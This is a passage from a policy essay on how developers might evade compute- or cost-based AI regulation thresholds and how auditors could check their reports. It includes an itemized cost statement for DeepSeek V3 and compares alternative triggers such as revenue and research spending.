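The simplest way to shrink a count is to move work into a stage the rule ignores. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its act. Since then, developers have come to rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reasoning training and reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), and laws often ignore this work.

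Such a move leaves a large gap between the computing a developer had and the computing it reported. The gap would show up in the scheduler log for the whole cluster, which lists every job with its GPUs and its start and end times. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs supplies about 1.47 million GPU hours in a 30-day month. An auditor can require the developer to assign each hour to the model, to other work or to idle time, and then ask what the other work was. For rented machines, the auditor can use the cloud provider's invoices in the same way.

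Two companies can also split a run so that each stays below the limit. The Commission counts later development by the provider "or on behalf of the provider", which covers contractors but not an independent company that takes over a model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test for such a company is whether its own training exceeds a third of the original model's. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵, but the second company has added less than a third, so the one-third test alone would not cover the model. In its draft, the AI Office added the two amounts if the second company knew, or should have known, the first amount.

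The one-third test lets anyone add a lot of training to an open model without reaching the threshold. R1's added training took about 5 percent as many GPU hours as V3's, so an outside company could have made R1 from V3's base and stayed far below one third. To find a run split between companies, an auditor needs their contracts, the logs showing who had access to the cluster, and the record of when the weights were transferred. A drafter can remove the incentive to split a run by counting all the training behind the released weights, whoever paid for it.

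A cost rule, unlike an operations count, lets the developer choose a favorable price. In one comparison of cloud providers, posted H100 prices ranged from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. A run of 60 million GPU hours would cost $89 million at the lowest price and $419 million at the highest. If the law requires only an "average" price, a developer whose costs are near $100 million will look for a low one. An auditor can compare the price in the assessment with the developer's rental contracts from the same months, and ask for every quote the developer collected, including those it did not use. It would be better still to remove the choice by specifying the price index, chip type, contract length and date in the law.

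A developer can also train a base model partway, release it openly and wait until it qualifies for the exemption that Casper and colleagues propose for free public models. The Commission prevents this by counting the training behind any existing weights that go into a new model. However, it does not count work spent generating publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could keep that work out of the total by publishing its generated examples shortly before using them.

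A log of saved copies would expose both versions if it gives each copy's date, its digital fingerprint and the copy it started from. If the training record shows low error from the first step, the run started from weights that were already trained, because a new model begins with random weights and predicts little better than chance. To check data, the auditor can compare its publication date with the dates of the jobs that generated it.

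### An itemized statement for V3

The draft below applies Casper and colleagues' broad count to V3, using DeepSeek's rate of $2 per H800 hour. Lines with no public figure are marked as unknown. A rule should forbid developers from entering zero for these lines, because a total that counts unknown costs as zero looks complete.

| Line | GPU hours | Cost | Record an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
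| 1. Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | Scheduler log, since the published hours look calculated |
| 2. Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | Scheduler log |
| 3. Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | Scheduler log |
| Final run as published | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | |
| 4. Failures and restarts missing from line 1 | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | Failure log and saved copies |
| 5. Added training of the internal R1 teacher | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN ($294,000 for the released R1) | Teacher's own statement |
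| 6. V2.5 and the expert models | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | Their own statements |
| 7. Generating examples, including rejected ones | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | Generation log |
| 8. Ablations and scaling tests | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | Scheduler log, with a purpose for each job |
| 9. Abandoned full-size runs | None reported | None reported | Scheduler log |
| 10. Purchased data and model answers | Not applicable | UNKNOWN | Invoices and license agreements |
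| Total | At least 2,788,000 | At least $5,576,000 | |

The statement has no line for salaries or hardware purchases because Casper and colleagues exclude them. It would also have to name every company that supplied computing, give the source and date of the price, and be signed by someone liable for errors. Estimates that include experiments put the cost of V3's computing at roughly $7 million to $58 million, so line 8 alone could exceed the total cost DeepSeek published.

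A developer would need to prepare the statement twice, as a forecast before training and as an account afterwards. The Commission already expects developers to estimate their operations before the large pre-training run, to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the limit, and otherwise to keep monitoring. An auditor could also compare the forecast with the account to see whether a developer habitually underestimates.

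An auditor can check lines 1 to 3 with the method of Erben and colleagues, who would have every developer report two estimates of the operations used, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and training tokens, and take their geometric mean. In 23 such pairs, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. For V3's pre-training, the hardware estimate is 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed DeepSeek reported, and the other is 3.3 × 10²⁴. Their mean is about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

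This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek appears to have calculated the chips' speed from the number of operations in the model, so the hardware estimate partly repeats the parameter estimate. An independent check has to start from something else, such as electricity use, which Erben and colleagues also suggest. If each GPU and its share of the server and cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, V3's cluster drew about 2.9 megawatts for 57 days, or 3.9 gigawatt-hours in total. The power company's bill for those weeks would show whether that total is right.

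Erben and colleagues would treat two estimates as implausible if they differ by more than a factor of ten. That may be enough to detect a very large undeclared run, but it is far too loose for a rule triggered by dollar cost. A $900 million run reported as $95 million would pass. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported computing. V3 was such a model, and people doubted its figures for that reason, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek underreported, so an unusually good score is only a reason to ask for the logs.

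None of these checks can find a cluster that the auditor doesn't know about. Erben and colleagues list remedies, including a register of large clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers, but doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements. In practice, much depends on companies' cooperation. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

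### Other triggers and whom they miss

A rule that covers any training run exceeding either a cost threshold or a compute threshold is harder to evade than one that requires both. A low hourly chip price doesn't reduce the number of operations, and a design that needs fewer operations may still be expensive if the chips run slowly. But the rule doesn't cover a capable model that falls below both thresholds, such as V3.

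California's SB 53 and New York's amended act reserve their heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Revenue is much easier to audit than training cost because companies already record it for tax and investors, and nobody has to divide it among models.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build, though. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product could use 10²⁷ operations to train a model and still avoid the heaviest duties. New York's test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion avoids those duties for another year. A drafter has to include the revenue of parent companies and affiliates, or a large company could escape the test by placing its research in a subsidiary with no customers.

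In 2025, a Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation, which applies to companies instead of individual models, proposed using a developer's yearly research spending. This would cover the rich laboratory without customers. It would also make it unnecessary to divide joint costs among models, since the company's total is what counts. The choice of amount matters a good deal:

| Developer | Yearly spending | Above $100 million? | Above $1 billion? |
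|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, R&D computing | $141 million | Yes | No |
| Z.ai, R&D computing | $216 million | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, whole company, Lambert's estimate | About $500 million | Probably | Probably not |
| OpenAI, R&D computing, 2024 | About $5 billion | Yes | Yes |

The two amounts are only illustrations, and the figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI exclude research salaries. A $1 billion trigger would probably not cover the developer of V3, and neither amount would cover a small team that distills a strong model for a few thousand dollars.

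The rule also needs to define "research." Anthropic's accounts group training and research with employees' everyday use of Claude. The total was nearly $6 billion in half a year, so Anthropic exceeds $1 billion whether or not that everyday use counts. But a company that spends $1.1 billion could fall above or below $1 billion depending on the definition, so it would have a strong incentive to classify some of its research as product support.

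### The case against broad counting

A broad count closes loopholes but requires a lot of paperwork for small amounts. A thousand small scaling tests might add only $200,000, too little to matter for a $100 million threshold, yet each would need an entry and a purpose. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor work totaling less than 20 percent of the cost. This saves effort but can leave almost a fifth of the cost without detailed records.

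Developers also have a fair objection that detailed disclosure would help their rivals. A rival that saw a list of experiments, with the GPU hours spent on each, would learn which ideas the lab took seriously and could skip some of the exploration. Cloud providers have similar worries about their customers' data. A law can address most of these concerns by having developers file the individual cost lines confidentially and publish only the total and the auditor's opinion, although the public then has to trust the auditor.

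Disputes over how to allocate shared costs are harder to fix. If a developer can choose how to divide the cost of shared research among its models, it will choose a rule that keeps each model below the trigger. An auditor can confirm that the developer followed its rule, but not that the result is the model's true cost.

For that reason, it seems better to require developers to report more than what counts toward the trigger. The trigger would count the final run, abandoned full-size attempts, teacher models the developer trained itself, and the generation of private data. These are large jobs that leave logs, and a rule can count the full cost of each toward every model that used it. Developers would also report ablations, but these wouldn't count toward the trigger. A developer could still hide a large run by calling it an ablation, so the auditor would first check the largest jobs listed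 as ablations.

Any such limit will sometimes misclassify a model, which matters less if exceeding it leads only to a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using an operations limit this way, to select models for notification and testing, and updating it as the technology changes. The same approach suits a dollar limit. It also helps if regulators can act on a strong model below the limit, as the Commission can by designating a model on its own initiative.
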